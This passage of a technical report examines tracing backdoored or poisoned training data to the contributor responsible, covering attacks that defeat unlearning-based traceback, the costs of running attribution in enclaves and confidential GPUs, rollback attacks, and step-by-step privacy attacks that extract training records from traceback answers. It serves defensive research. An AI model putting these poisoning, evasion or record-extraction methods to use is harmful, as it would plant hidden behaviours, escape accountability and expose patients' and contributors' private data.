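The *UTrace* team also designed two attacks that exploit unlearning's dependence on the model's confidence in the attacker's answer.

Noisy BadNets gives many of the stamped images random labels. This makes the model unsure about the trigger, so unlearning the poison can lower its confidence only slightly. Unlearning caught 22% with one culprit and none with four. The gradient scores caught more than 99% with one and 95% with four.

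The permutation backdoor assigns each class its own wrong label, so the model might label a stamped cat a truck and a stamped ship a frog. To give the assigned label, the model must first recognise what the image shows. Unlearning an honest contributor's data can damage that ability and weaken the attack, which makes the honest contributor look responsible. Unlearning identified 79% of culprits who acted alone and 19% of those in groups of four, while the gradient scores identified 100% and 78%.

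When the team combined the two tricks and used a single culprit, the average precision of unlearning fell to 0.32, little better than the 0.29 expected from putting ten contributors in random order. The gradient scores ranked the culprit first every time.

These tests favour the gradient scores, because the team used its knowledge of how unlearning works to design the attacks and built no equivalent attack on its own method. But there is other evidence against relying on unlearning. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* reports that existing approximate methods failed to remove the effects of several kinds of poison from image classifiers and language models, even with a relatively large compute budget. Traceback can tolerate incomplete removal, because unlearning the guilty contributor's data only has to change the model more than unlearning anyone else's, but a small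 change still does not prove that a contributor is innocent.

Other gradient-based methods have also performed poorly. Li, Li and colleagues found in *Using Influence Functions to Unlearn Poisons* that even advanced influence functions such as EK-FAC did not reliably connect a poisoned test example with the poisoned subset of the training data. A contributor's share is also a subset of the training data. The strong BadNets results therefore support this particular combination of cosine similarity, several checkpoints and top-k averaging, but don't show that influence scores in general can identify a contributor.

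### What could mislead the scores

The enclave has to choose its checkpoints before anyone knows about the attack. The team spaced them evenly, and acknowledges that this may work poorly if the model learns the backdoor very early or very late. Late learning is a particular problem because the score weights each checkpoint by its learning rate. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the learning rate fell tenfold after 10, 20 and 25 of the 30 epochs. The checkpoints from the first ten epochs therefore carry about 90% of the total weight, and poison that affected the model only near the end would have little effect on the scores.

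Poison might also work indirectly. The method assumes that poisoned examples push the model in roughly the same direction as training on the faulty input would. All ten attacks the team tried met this assumption, but an attacker might find examples that change how the earlier layers represent images, with the backdoor only as a side effect. Sketches of the last layer alone could miss this. Training a language model on old-fashioned bird names made it act as if it were living in the 19th century, which may be a similar case. The team tested only classifiers, so it is unknown how well the method works on models that write text.

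#### Honest contributors with unusual data

The contributors in these experiments had almost the same mix of classes, which is unlikely among real hospitals or banks. Suppose contributor F runs the only children's hospital in the pool. When the model makes an ordinary mistake about a child, the most similar gradients will probably come from F's data, because no other contributor has many records of children. F's score could then exceed a threshold that the investigators had set using a pool of contributors with similar data. If they raised the threshold to protect F, they would miss weaker attacks.

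A contributor with more data also has more chances of a high score, so its top 32 scores will look more suspicious even if all its examples are harmless. If harmless scores follow a normal distribution, the average of the top 32 is about 2.8 standard deviations above the mean for a contributor with 5,000 examples, roughly the number of images each of the team's contributors had, and about 3.7 for one with 100,000. A large hospital in a pool of small clinics would therefore need a higher threshold than the clinics. These figures are statistical estimates, and real scores may have more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts.

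Work on federated learning, in which participants keep their data and send in model updates, gives another reason for caution. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* found that defences applied during training often had limited effect when participants' data differed greatly or many participants were malicious. Traceback methods differ from these defences but must also tell unusual data from harmful data.

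Poison also made up 1% to 5% of the CIFAR-10 training data, a much higher proportion than in G's case, where it made up 0.05% of the ten contributors' pool. Top-k averaging depends more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share, so G's 500 might still stand out. But their scores would be compared with the most extreme of the 100,000 scores in each honest contributor's data, and no experiment has tested that.

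### From MPC to an enclave

The *UTrace* team designed the method for MPC and measured its cost on servers with 36 virtual processors and 72 gigabytes of memory each, connected by a fast local network. Semi-honest servers follow the protocol but may try to learn from what they see, while malicious ones may also break the rules. These are the times for CIFAR-10:

| Task | Semi-honest servers | Malicious servers |
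|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing for gradient scores | 374 hours | 1,372 hours |
| Preprocessing for Camel | 696 hours | 2,734 hours |
| One traceback query with gradient scores | 44–48 seconds | 187–217 seconds |

The servers do the preprocessing only once. For the gradient scores, it takes 16 days with semi-honest servers and 57 with malicious ones, about half as long as for Camel. Camel answers queries faster, in 27 seconds with malicious servers, because it runs the faulty input through ten prepared models instead of computing gradients at 50 checkpoints.

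Network delay greatly affects the running time because the servers exchange messages throughout the computation. With a round-trip delay of 80 milliseconds, as between distant data centres, a gradient query took about 105 minutes with semi-honest servers and more than six hours with malicious ones.

An enclave would avoid those exchanges. Last-layer gradients take little more compute than a forward pass through the network, so the 50 checkpoints need about 50 forward passes over the training data. If a full training step takes about three times as much compute as a forward pass, the 30 epochs of training are equivalent to 90 passes. By that estimate, preparing the sketches would add a little over half to the compute needed for training.

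An enclave that computed the same scores should produce essentially the same ranking. But *UTrace* reports no enclave version, and nobody has measured the method's speed inside an enclave.

To select the top scores, the MPC version sorts each contributor's scores with an oblivious algorithm, whose pattern of memory accesses reveals nothing about the values. It attaches the numbers needed for the final calculation to the rows it sorts, so it never has to look up a chosen example by its position. An enclave version would need to keep the oblivious sort or find a substitute, because ordinary sorting code could reveal something about the scores to an operator who watched its memory accesses.

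## Does the work fit in enclave memory, and what does it cost at model scale?

A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, about 110 times the protected memory that CalTrain's enclave had in 2018. Enclaves can now hold such a model, and some include GPUs, so memory no longer rules out any of the three ways to trace a fault. The main limits now are the speed of the encrypted links between chips and the amount of computation.

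### From 128 megabytes to whole machines

SGX reserves a fixed region of memory for enclaves. If a program needs more, the processor has to move blocks of data, called pages, between that region and ordinary memory, encrypting each page as it leaves and decrypting and checking it when it returns. Training uses all of a model's parameters at every step, so if the model doesn't fit, the processor has to keep moving pages. Gu and colleagues split CalTrain's network in two partly to avoid this.

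In 2021, Zhang and colleagues measured SGX's performance on a Microsoft Azure machine with 32 gigabytes of memory, of which an enclave could use only 168 megabytes without paging. Training a small image classifier took 2.9 times as long inside the enclave as outside, even with batches so small that the job barely exceeded the limit. Larger batches normally speed up training, but in the enclave the gain did not last as the batches grew. Their system, Citadel, gets around the limit by dividing the work among many enclaves. Training ran 4.7 to 19.6 times as fast with 32 enclaves as with one.

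Intel's server processors from 2021 onwards raised the SGX limit to as much as 512 gigabytes per processor. By then the industry was moving towards confidential virtual machines, which protect an entire operating system and everything running on it. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Yang, Sonji and Jog (2025) explain in *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems* that TDX avoids the SGX limit because its encryption doesn't need the extra records that SGX had to store about encrypted memory. TDX can therefore cover all the memory in a machine, which was a terabyte in their test server.

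Programs also run in a confidential virtual machine without changes, but contributors have to trust much more software. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) point out in *EnclaveX* that an administrator of Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing cloud programs, can open a session inside a confidential virtual machine and read its data. Their system, EnclaveX, therefore gives decryption keys only to a specific program that has passed attestation, and it disables the operating system's memory dumps. Attesting the virtual machine, the GPU and the program took about 1.2 seconds in total, which is negligible compared with the length of a training run.

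Nvidia's H100, from its Hopper generation, was the first commercial GPU with a confidential mode. The H200 is a version with more memory, and the B200 and B300 belong to the next generation, Blackwell. Both generations encrypt traffic between the GPU and the main processor, but only Blackwell encrypts NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs (Verma and Drean, 2026, *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*). On Hopper, gradients computed from the sealed pool would cross NVLink unencrypted.

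| Hardware | Protected memory | Connection between GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| SGX enclave, 2018 | 128 MB | No GPU |
| SGX enclave on Azure, 2021 | 168 MB | No GPU |
| H100 NVL | 94 GB | Not encrypted |
| H200 | 141 GB | Not encrypted |
| B200 | 183 GB | Encrypted |

The B200 figure comes from *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), which found that confidential mode takes up only 700 megabytes of the GPU's memory. The main processor's memory adds to these totals. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) describes a confidential machine rented from Azure that had 320 gigabytes of main-processor memory in addition to an H100.

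Training a 7-billion-parameter model usually takes about 16 bytes per parameter, because the training program also stores gradients and running averages. That comes to 112 gigabytes, plus the intermediate results for each batch. This could fit on one B200 but would have to be split across more than one H100. Computing gradients for attribution needs only the parameters and one gradient, or 28 gigabytes plus intermediate results, which could fit on a single GPU of either type.

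### Where the time goes

A confidential GPU does not encrypt its own memory, because the memory chips sit in the same package as the processor and the design assumes that an attacker cannot tap the tiny connections between them. Calculations inside the package therefore run at almost full speed. Yang and colleagues found that GPU programs took 0.48% longer on average once they had their data. Most of the delay comes from moving data and commands into and out of the package.

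To send data from a confidential virtual machine to an H100:

1. The program prepares the data in the virtual machine's protected memory.
2. The main processor encrypts the data with AES-GCM.
3. It copies the encrypted data to a bounce buffer, an area of unprotected memory that the GPU can reach.
4. The GPU fetches the encrypted data from the buffer.
5. The GPU decrypts the data and stores it in its own memory.

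The encryption in step 2 is the bottleneck. In Yang and colleagues' tests, transfers peaked at 3.03 gigabytes a second, just below the 3.36 gigabytes a second that one processor core could encrypt. Asad and Grunseid reached about 10 gigabytes a second with a newer processor and a B200 GPU, but unprotected transfers can exceed 50 gigabytes a second. Using more cores did not help, because each GPU's secure connection runs on a single core. With 16 threads sending data at once, the speed fell to 5.4 gigabytes a second.

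Confidential mode also added about 12 microseconds each time the main processor told the B200 GPU to run a piece of code. A training step can involve thousands of these commands, and the delay matters most when each one gives the GPU little to do. Larger batches help because they give the GPU more work per command.

Intel and AMD have designed hardware encryption for the link, which would remove the need for the bounce buffer, but Schambach and colleagues report that Nvidia's confidential GPUs do not yet support it.

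Programmers also have to avoid a new form of paging called unified virtual memory, which lets a program treat the GPU's memory and the main memory as one and moves pages between them automatically. In Yang and colleagues' tests without confidential mode, programs on the GPU ran 5.29 times slower on average with this feature than when they copied their data in advance. In confidential mode, they ran about 189 times slower. If the training log is larger than the GPU's memory, the traceback code should therefore load it in large blocks instead of relying on automatic paging.

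The order of the work also affects how long it takes. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, repeatedly swapped language models in and out of an H100. Throughput was 45–70% higher without confidential mode, mainly because loading each model in that mode requires encryption. An influence calculation that uses ten checkpoints could be slowed in the same way. A 14-gigabyte checkpoint takes 1.4 seconds to load at 10 gigabytes a second and 4.6 seconds at 3.03. The code should load each checkpoint once and run every training example through it, instead of loading all ten for each example.

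### What confidential mode costs

The measured slowdowns vary widely, even for similar hardware.

| Work | Hardware | Effect of confidential mode | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating text | One H100 | Under 10% overhead | *Confidential LLM Inference* |
| Generating text | One H200 | 35–63% less throughput | Schambach and colleagues |
| Generating text | One B200 | Under 1% overhead with modified software, 34–39% without | Asad and Grunseid |
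| Training image classifiers | One H100 | 7% less throughput with batches of 1,024, 24% less with batches of 64 | Yang and colleagues |
| Training language models | Eight B200s | 10–13% more time | Asad and Grunseid |
| Fine-tuning all parameters | Eight H200s or B300s | 18–21% less throughput | Verma and Drean |
| Fine-tuning an adapter | Eight H200s or B300s | 30–32% less throughput | Verma and Drean |

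#### Inference

Much of the variation in text generation comes from software. After producing each token, the GPU copies it to the main processor. Normally the program prepares the next step during the copy, but in confidential mode it may have to wait for the copy to finish. Asad and Grunseid moved the copy to a background thread, which removed almost all the slowdown on one GPU.

To fingerprint a training set, the model reads each document once and generates no text. The closest measurement is the time a model takes to read its input and produce a first token. Schambach and colleagues found that confidential mode increased this time by 38% for 32-token inputs but only 11% for 1,024-token inputs. It would probably slow the fingerprinting of long documents in large batches even less, though nobody seems to have measured this.

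#### Training on one GPU

Yang and colleagues trained six image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. With batches of 64 images, training took 31% longer on average in confidential mode, and up to 53% longer for one model. With batches of 1,024, training took only 6.7% longer on average.

Influence scores need a separate gradient for each example, which complicates the choice of batch size. With a 7-billion-parameter model, a GPU takes about a tenth of a second to process a 1,000-token document. If that takes a thousand commands, a 12-microsecond delay on each adds about 11% to the processing time, unless the program can send commands while the GPU is still working. This estimate falls within the range that Yang and colleagues measured for training.

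#### Training on several GPUs

GPUs that train a model together must exchange results at every step. Asad and Grunseid trained a 41-billion-parameter model on eight B200s, and confidential mode raised the time per step from 13.95 to 15.8 seconds, or about 13%. They attribute the whole difference to encrypted traffic between the GPUs. When they used 8-bit numbers to speed up the calculations, the slowdown grew to 24%, because the exchanges then took up a larger share of each step.

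Verma and Drean are less sure that encryption is to blame. They found a similar fixed delay for each exchange on Hopper, which does not encrypt NVLink, and suspect the GPU's firmware. They also found that the delays slowed adapter training proportionally more than full-model training. An adapter has few parameters to update, but training it still requires most of the same GPU commands and exchanges, so the delays make up more of the total time.

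An earlier study, *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025), estimated a much larger slowdown. Training on four GPUs would take 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for the language model GPT-2 XL. But Nvidia had not released the drivers for this kind of training, so the team simulated the encryption with its own GPU code. They checked the simulation against a single real H100, which could not show how fast encrypted exchanges between GPUs would be. The later measurements on real hardware suggest that the simulation was much too slow.

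The GPUs normally exchange gradients in many small pieces while they are still calculating, and each piece needs its own encryption and checks. In the study, combining these into larger pieces reduced the slowdown for GPT-2 XL on four GPUs from 41.6 times to about three times.

The multi-GPU measurements on real hardware come from people with a commercial interest in the technology. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, and Verma and Drean work at Tinfoil, which runs AI models in enclaves for customers. Verma and Drean's training figures come from only one run in each mode. The academic studies used either a single GPU or imitated encryption, so there still seems to be no independent test of multi-GPU training in confidential mode.

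### How much the enclave has to store

Saving the full gradient of every training example is impractical for a 7-billion-parameter model. At two bytes per number, each gradient takes up 14 gigabytes, so the pool's million examples would need 14 petabytes for a single checkpoint. Moving them over one encrypted link at 10 gigabytes a second would take 16 days.

Sketches and fingerprints are far smaller:

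| Record | Calculation per example | One million examples |
|---|---|---|
| Full gradient at one checkpoint | 7 billion × 2 bytes = 14 GB | 14 PB |
| Sketches at ten checkpoints | 4,096 × 2 bytes × 10 = 82 KB | 82 GB |
| One fingerprint | 2,622 × 4 bytes = 10.5 KB | 10.5 GB |

The ten checkpoints add 140 gigabytes, bringing the whole training log to about 230 gigabytes. That would fit on an ordinary disk or in the memory of a large confidential virtual machine.

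The random matrix that produces the sketches is a bigger problem. It has 4,096 rows and 7 billion columns, so it would take up 57 terabytes at two bytes per entry. The enclave can save the seed instead and regenerate the matrix a piece at a time, but it still has to multiply the matrix by each example's gradient. This takes about 57 trillion operations per example, more than the 42 trillion needed to compute the gradient of a 1,000-token document. Sketching only the last layers, as *UTrace* does, avoids most of this work. So does compressing each layer's inputs and errors separately, before multiplying them to form the gradient.

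A million documents of 1,000 tokens contain a billion tokens, a reasonable size for fine-tuning. Pretraining a 7-billion-parameter model might take a trillion tokens, or a billion such documents. The sketches would take up 82 terabytes and the fingerprints 10.5 terabytes. An organisation that can pretrain a model can probably afford the disks, but the enclave would have to read the records in portions.

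### Reading from sealed storage

The sealed pool can stay on an ordinary disk. The enclave reads a block of encrypted examples, checks their tags, decrypts them, uses them, and erases them from memory before reading the next block. Text is compact enough that this adds very little time. At about four bytes per token, a trillion tokens take up 4 terabytes, which could cross the link to one GPU in 22 minutes even at 3.03 gigabytes a second. Images take up more space, and in Lee and colleagues' imitation of two-GPU training, encrypting them on the main processor took 8.6% of the time for one image classifier.

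Traceback should also spend nearly all its time moving data. To trace one fault in the fine-tuned model, the enclave would have to load ten checkpoints, which takes 14 to 46 seconds at the two measured link speeds, and then read 82 gigabytes of sketches, which takes another 8 to 27 seconds. Computing the gradients for a 1,000-token input takes about one second. The whole query should therefore take around a minute, provided the disk can supply data as fast as the link can carry it.

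#### Old files with valid tags

Encryption alone doesn't stop the operator from giving the enclave an out-of-date file, which is called a replay or rollback attack. Suppose contributor G uploads clean data, then replaces it with a poisoned version before training begins. When the investigation starts, an operator colluding with G puts the clean version back. Both versions have valid authentication tags because G encrypted them with the same key. The enclave would therefore search the clean files and find nothing.

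A hash tree prevents a later enclave from accepting altered training data. When training begins, the enclave hashes every example, then hashes each pair of hashes, and so on until one hash remains, called the root. Changing any example changes the root. Each contributor keeps a copy of the root, which is 32 bytes long, and a later enclave refuses any data that don't match it. Checking one example in a pool of a million takes about 20 hashes. The whole tree for that pool takes 64 megabytes, so it would have fitted even in CalTrain's enclave.

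A root protects data that never change, but the training log grows during the run. If the machine crashes after the seventh checkpoint, the operator could restart the enclave with the log as it stood after the fourth. The enclave loses its memory in the crash, so it can't detect that three checkpoints are missing. Numbering the records doesn't solve this, because the first four still form a complete sequence. Something outside the operator's control must store the latest number, such as a tamper-resistant hardware counter or a server run by the contributors. Zhang and colleagues leave rollback attacks out of Citadel's design and refer to existing defences.

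The contributors also have to decide who keeps the key to the log. SGX can derive a key from a secret built into the processor and the identity of the code, so that only the same code on the same machine can decrypt the data. Such a key wouldn't work for an investigation months later, which needs new code and may have to run on a different machine. A separate key service in its own enclave could keep the key and release it to any traceback program that the contributors approve. EnclaveX includes such a service, though not for traceback.

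### How much computation each method takes

A common rule estimates the computation for training a language model as

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

Each token requires about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to compute the gradients. A model with 7 billion parameters therefore needs about 4.2 × 10²² operations to compute gradients for a trillion tokens.

A recent GPU, which can realistically perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would take about 29,000 hours. Asad and Grunseid report 5.5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, apparently for each B200, for their 41-billion-parameter model in confidential mode. Fine-tuning on a billion tokens takes a thousandth of the computation, or about 29 GPU-hours.

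The table applies the same rule to the traceback methods. Its figures are calculated, not measured. The last column adds the measured slowdowns, which are 13% to 27% more time for training on several GPUs and 7% to 31% more for work that one GPU can do alone. The 27% is Verma and Drean's 21% loss of throughput expressed as added time.

| Job | Operations for pretraining | GPU-hours for pretraining | GPU-hours for fine-tuning | Fine-tuning in confidential mode |
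|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train the model once | 4.2 × 10²² | 29,000 | 29 | 33–37 |
| Compute fingerprints | 1.4 × 10²² | 9,700 | 9.7 | 10–13 |
| Retrain once without each contributor | 3.8 × 10²³ | 260,000 | 260 | 300–330 |
| Compute gradients at ten checkpoints | 4.2 × 10²³ | 290,000 | 290 | 310–380 |
| Retrain on 40 random halves of the pool | 8.4 × 10²³ | 580,000 | 580 | 660–740 |
| Retrain 55 times, with five seeds | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 1,460,000 | 1,460 | 1,650–1,850 |

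Computing gradients at ten checkpoints takes slightly more compute than retraining once without each of the ten contributors, even though influence scores are meant to save compute. Each retraining run uses nine-tenths of the data, so the ten runs together take as much compute as nine full runs. A gradient pass at one checkpoint takes as much as a full run, so ten passes take as much as ten. Influence scores need less compute than retraining only if they use fewer checkpoints or fewer layers, or if the comparison is with repeated retraining. *UTrace* could use 50 checkpoints on CIFAR-10 because it used only the last layer's gradients.

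#### Saving gradients during training

The enclave could avoid most of the extra work by saving its sketches during training. The GPU already computes each example's contribution to the gradient, but it normally sums the batch without keeping the separate contributions. Modified code could compress and save each contribution before summing them. That would slow training somewhat, but the enclave wouldn't have to process the data again.

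A single pass over the data, however, would give each example only one sketch, made with the parameters as they were when training reached it. One of G's images might be sketched in the first hour of training and another in the last. The enclave would have to compare each sketch with the faulty input's gradient at the nearest checkpoint, using the same random matrix for all the sketches made around that time. The log would shrink from 82 gigabytes of sketches to 8.2, but the scores would lose the benefit of averaging over several checkpoints. *UTrace*'s results don't show whether its rankings would still be accurate with only one sketch per example.

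#### Pretraining needs many machines

One machine with eight GPUs would take 152 days to pretrain the model, even without the slowdown from confidential mode. Fifteen such machines could do it in about ten days, but they would have to exchange gradients over a network. In confidential mode, Nvidia's GPUs can't send data directly to the network card, so the data have to pass through the main processor on each machine, using the slow encrypted link at both ends. Asad and Grunseid describe this problem but don't measure it, and Lee and colleagues expect encryption on the main processor to become the major bottleneck.

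By a rough calculation, 120 GPUs need about 3.5 seconds of computation per step with batches of 4 million tokens, and each machine has to send and receive about 26 gigabytes. If a machine's eight GPUs share this equally, each over its own link at 10 gigabytes a second, the transfers take about a third of a second and add roughly 10% to the step. If everything goes through one such link, they take 2.6 seconds and add about 75%. The network itself could add more time.

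Attribution avoids most of this traffic because each GPU can hold its own copy of a checkpoint and process different training examples without exchanging anything with the others. Each GPU only has to output a sketch of about 8 kilobytes per example. The slowdown should therefore be closer to the single-GPU measurements, however many machines take part, but this too is an inference.

### What ten contributors could afford

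For a model fine-tuned on a billion tokens, even the most thorough test in the table is affordable. Retraining 55 times in confidential mode would take one eight-GPU machine nine or ten days and cost about $5,000, assuming a price of $3 per GPU-hour. The contributors therefore don't have to accuse anyone based on influence scores alone.

Training on 40 random halves of the pool would take less than half as much compute, and could also expose two contributors who had each supplied enough poison to plant the backdoor. The enclave could train these models immediately after the original one, while it still had everyone's data. At 14 gigabytes each, the 40 models would take up 560 gigabytes. When someone reported a fault, the enclave would only have to test the trigger on each stored model. As with stored sketches, the contributors could delete their data in the meantime. Gradient sketches would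 still help find which of G's examples were responsible.

Repeating pretraining once without each contributor, however, would cost nine times as much as training the original model. The 55-run test would cost 50 times as much, or over $4 million at the same assumed price. A group of organisations that pooled their resources to train one model is unlikely to pay for that test.

Even on a smaller model, the retraining tests would take more than four times as many GPU-hours as training the original model. Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor took hold just as easily in small models, so the enclave could run the tests on one with 600 million parameters. But it could not also train on a random 1% of the documents, because that sample would contain only about 1% of the poison. Training the small model once on all trillion tokens takes 2,500 GPU-hours, and the 55-run test would take 125,000.

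A two-stage search is more realistic. The enclave would use the finished model to compute fingerprints for all billion documents, which would take about a third of the compute used to train it. When someone reported a fault, the enclave would select the million documents closest to the faulty input and compute gradients only for those. At ten checkpoints this would take 290 GPU-hours before the slowdown from confidential mode, or 1% of the original training compute. The contributors would have to keep their encrypted data available. The first stage could also discard poisoned documents that don't resemble the faulty input, such as the outdated bird names in Betley and colleagues' experiment.

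## What does the answer reveal about the hidden data?

When an inquiry names contributor G, nine competitors learn that G's data introduced the model's backdoor. The contributors set up the inquiry to get that disclosure. But the same program will process any input that someone reports as a fault, so a person can file a false report to search other people's records.

The form of the answer limits how much it can disclose. An answer chosen from N possibilities carries at most log₂ N bits of information. For ten contributors and a million training examples, simple arithmetic gives these limits:

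| Answer | Most it can carry | What it may disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no: did one contributor's data cause the fault? | 1 bit | Whether the pool contains anything like the reported input |
| One contributor's name | 3.3 bits | Who holds the data most like that input |
| All ten contributors in order | 21.8 bits | Whose data come next closest, and whose are least like it |
| A 16-bit score for each contributor | 160 bits | How close each contributor's data come |
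| A 16-bit score for each example | 2 MB | Which individual records are rare or influential |
| 500 training documents of 5,000 characters | 2.5 MB | The records themselves |

*UTrace* identifies only contributors, while CalTrain also identifies the original images. But the amount of information revealed is a poor guide to the harm, because a few bits can be very sensitive.

### A question shaped like a patient

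An insurer might have a copy of a man's chest scan but not know which hospital treated him. If it reports the scan as a fault and the scan was in the training data, CalTrain's search finds the scan's stored fingerprint at a distance of zero, along with the name of the hospital. If that hospital is a cancer clinic, the 3.3-bit answer reveals a diagnosis. *Threshold KNN-Shapley* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar point that if a medical database covers only patients with certain conditions, confirming that someone is in it reveals their state of health.

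Influence scores have the same weakness. If the reported input and label exactly match a training example, the two gradients in the influence formula are identical, so the score is positive whenever the curvature is positive in every direction. The score is largest for examples that the model fits badly or that few others resemble. With cosine similarity, an exact copy gets the highest possible value, 1, at every checkpoint. Averaging each contributor's top 32 scores gives some protection, because an exact match is only one of the 32 scores averaged. CalTrain's nearest-neighbour search has no such protection. These conclusions follow from the formulas, not from an attack on a working traceback system.

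### When the answer is a training example

In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019) studied the most revealing kind of answer, in which the system explains each prediction by returning the training examples that influenced it most, according to Koh and Liang's method. They tested it on three two-class problems: census records (Adult), hospital records (Hospital), and photographs of dogs and fish (Dog/Fish). All three models were logistic regressions, and the one for photographs was the last layer of a neural network. The results therefore don't cover influence scores computed over all the layers of a deep network.

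To check whether a record was in the training data, an attacker can submit it and see whether it comes back. If it does, it is certainly in the training data. With one example per answer, 10% of the Adult records came back when submitted, and with ten per answer, 75% of the Hospital records did. Five examples per answer revealed at least a quarter of each dataset on average.

Shokri and colleagues also found signs that outliers and some minorities were at greater risk. The four diabetic children in Koh and Liang's data, who dominated one prediction about a child, show how this could happen. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) describes attacks that target such records because an example with few neighbours is more likely to have a distinctive effect on the model.

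#### Recovering records the attacker has never seen

Random questions recovered few examples, because the same influential ones kept coming back. Shokri and colleagues therefore designed an attack that avoids them:

1. The attacker submits an input and saves the training example that the system returns.
2. The attacker works out which inputs would give every example found so far zero influence.
3. The attacker submits one of those inputs, so that a different example has to come back, and repeats the process.

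Each new example uses up one dimension of the input space, so the attack can recover roughly as many examples as there are features.

| Dataset | Training examples | Share recovered | Recovered on average | Features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog/Fish | 1,800 | 99.4% | 1,790 | 2,048 |
| Adult | 2,000 | 4.6% | 91.5 | 104 |
| Hospital | 2,000 | 4.0% | 81.1 | 127 |

The low percentages for Adult and Hospital are only partly reassuring. By the same reasoning, a last layer with 2,622 inputs would limit the attack to about 2,600 of the pool's million examples, or 0.26%, but each of those examples could be a patient's file.

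An attacker can also submit each recovered example as the next question and follow the chain. How much this recovers depends on which examples influence one another. From a random start, it typically recovered little more than the largest group in which every example eventually leads to every other. That group averaged 50 examples for Dog/Fish, 167 for Adult and 228 for Hospital, so Adult and Hospital, which had resisted the first attack, were more exposed to this one than Dog/Fish was.

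The enclave could instead show which parts of the faulty input affected the prediction. That might reveal the coloured square without returning any training data or naming anyone. Shokri and colleagues also tested this kind of explanation. They could infer membership from it on two datasets, one of purchases and one of hospital stays, but did no better than guessing on two others, Adult and Hospital, and the attack was ineffective on images.

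### Attacks on scores alone

Releasing only numbers is safer than releasing the examples, but the numbers can also leak information about the data. Wang and colleagues considered a data market in which each owner supplies one record and learns its Shapley value. They computed the values for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an input by a vote among the K closest training examples. An attacker submits a copy of someone else's record. If the original is already in the pool, the two records share the credit, so the copy tends to get a lower Shapley value than it would if the original were absent.

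To decide whether a value is suspiciously low, the attacker simulates 32 pools, computes the copy's value in each with and without the original, and fits a normal distribution to each set of values. The attacker then compares how likely the real value is under the two distributions. Wang and colleagues tried this on nine datasets, with 200 records in each pool. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The results ranged from 0.50 to 0.77, mostly nearer the lower end. They present the attack as a proof of concept and expect that better ones are possible. To use it on a sealed pool, a curious contributor would have to put the copied record into its own share before training.

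A newer attack needs no planted copy. Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues (2026), in *Curation Leaks*, examine organisations that use private records only to choose public training data. One common method gives each public example a TRAK score, which is its average influence on the private records. The attacker sees these scores and has a list of candidate records, some of which are in the private set. Because an average is linear, the scores satisfy

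s = A m

where s is the list of scores, A holds each candidate's influence value for each public example, and m shows which candidates are in the private set. The attacker solves for m by least squares. Averaging protects large private sets fairly well, but Wahdany and colleagues found that small ones remain highly vulnerable.

Traceback could produce equations of the same form. If the enclave publishes each contributor's average influence score for every reported fault, each report adds an equation about which records that contributor holds. The attacker would need good estimates of the influence values and a list that covers much of the contributor's data, because unlisted records act as noise. Nobody seems to have tried this attack, but it looks difficult against a contributor with 100,000 records and easier against a small clinic.

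Wahdany and colleagues also attack scores that give the similarity of the closest private record. A candidate whose similarity equals the published score is probably that record. A more similar candidate can't be in the private set, since it would have produced a higher score. By the same reasoning, a nearest distance of 0.4 in CalTrain rules out every record with the same label whose fingerprint is closer than that.

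### Many questions and shared answers

An answer that names one hospital reveals at most 3.3 bits, but a thousand answers could reveal up to 3,300. An attacker who knows part of a patient's record could choose questions with different ages, dates and diagnoses and see when the named hospital changes. Fu and colleagues warn that an attacker may be able to learn sensitive information by combining even approximate or noisy answers.

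Contributors can also share what they know to learn about another contributor's data. If there are ten contributors and the enclave announces that a rare surname occurs 12 times in their combined data, nine of them can add up their own counts, subtract the total from 12, and learn exactly how many times the surname occurs in the tenth contributor's data.

Shapley values are open to the same subtraction. As *Measuring the Hidden Cost of Data Valuation through Collective Disclosure* (2025) explains, one of the properties that define them is that the shares add up to the total value. For the ten contributors,

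φ_A + φ_B + … + φ_J = U(D) − U(∅)

where U is again the attack success, D the whole pool and ∅ an empty one. Anyone with the released model and the trigger can measure the first number, and the second is usually close to chance. If the total is 0.98 and nine contributors' shares add up to 0.02, the tenth must have 0.96, even if the enclave told each contributor only its own share.

### The arithmetic of an accusation

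Differential privacy limits all these attacks at once, including ones that nobody has thought of yet. A procedure M has (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any neighbouring datasets D and D′ and any set of outputs O,

Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

Privacy is "pure" when δ = 0. What the guarantee protects depends on the meaning of "neighbouring".

For privacy at the level of contributors, neighbouring pools differ in one contributor's entire share. Let D be the pool with G's 500 poisoned examples, D′ the same pool with clean data from G, and O the outcome that the enclave names G. Suppose the enclave names G in 1% of inquiries when G's data are clean. With ε = 1, the chance of naming G when its data are poisoned is at most

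e¹ × 0.01 ≈ 0.027, or 2.7%

To name a guilty G 90% of the time, e^ε must be at least 0.90/0.01 = 90, so ε must be at least ln 90, or about 4.5. A lower rate of false accusations makes the conflict worse:

| ε | Highest chance of naming a guilty G, with 1% false accusations | With 0.1% false accusations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.74% |
| 3 | 20% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 55% | 5.5% |
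| 4.5 | 90% | 9.0% |
| 6.8 | Over 99% | 90% |

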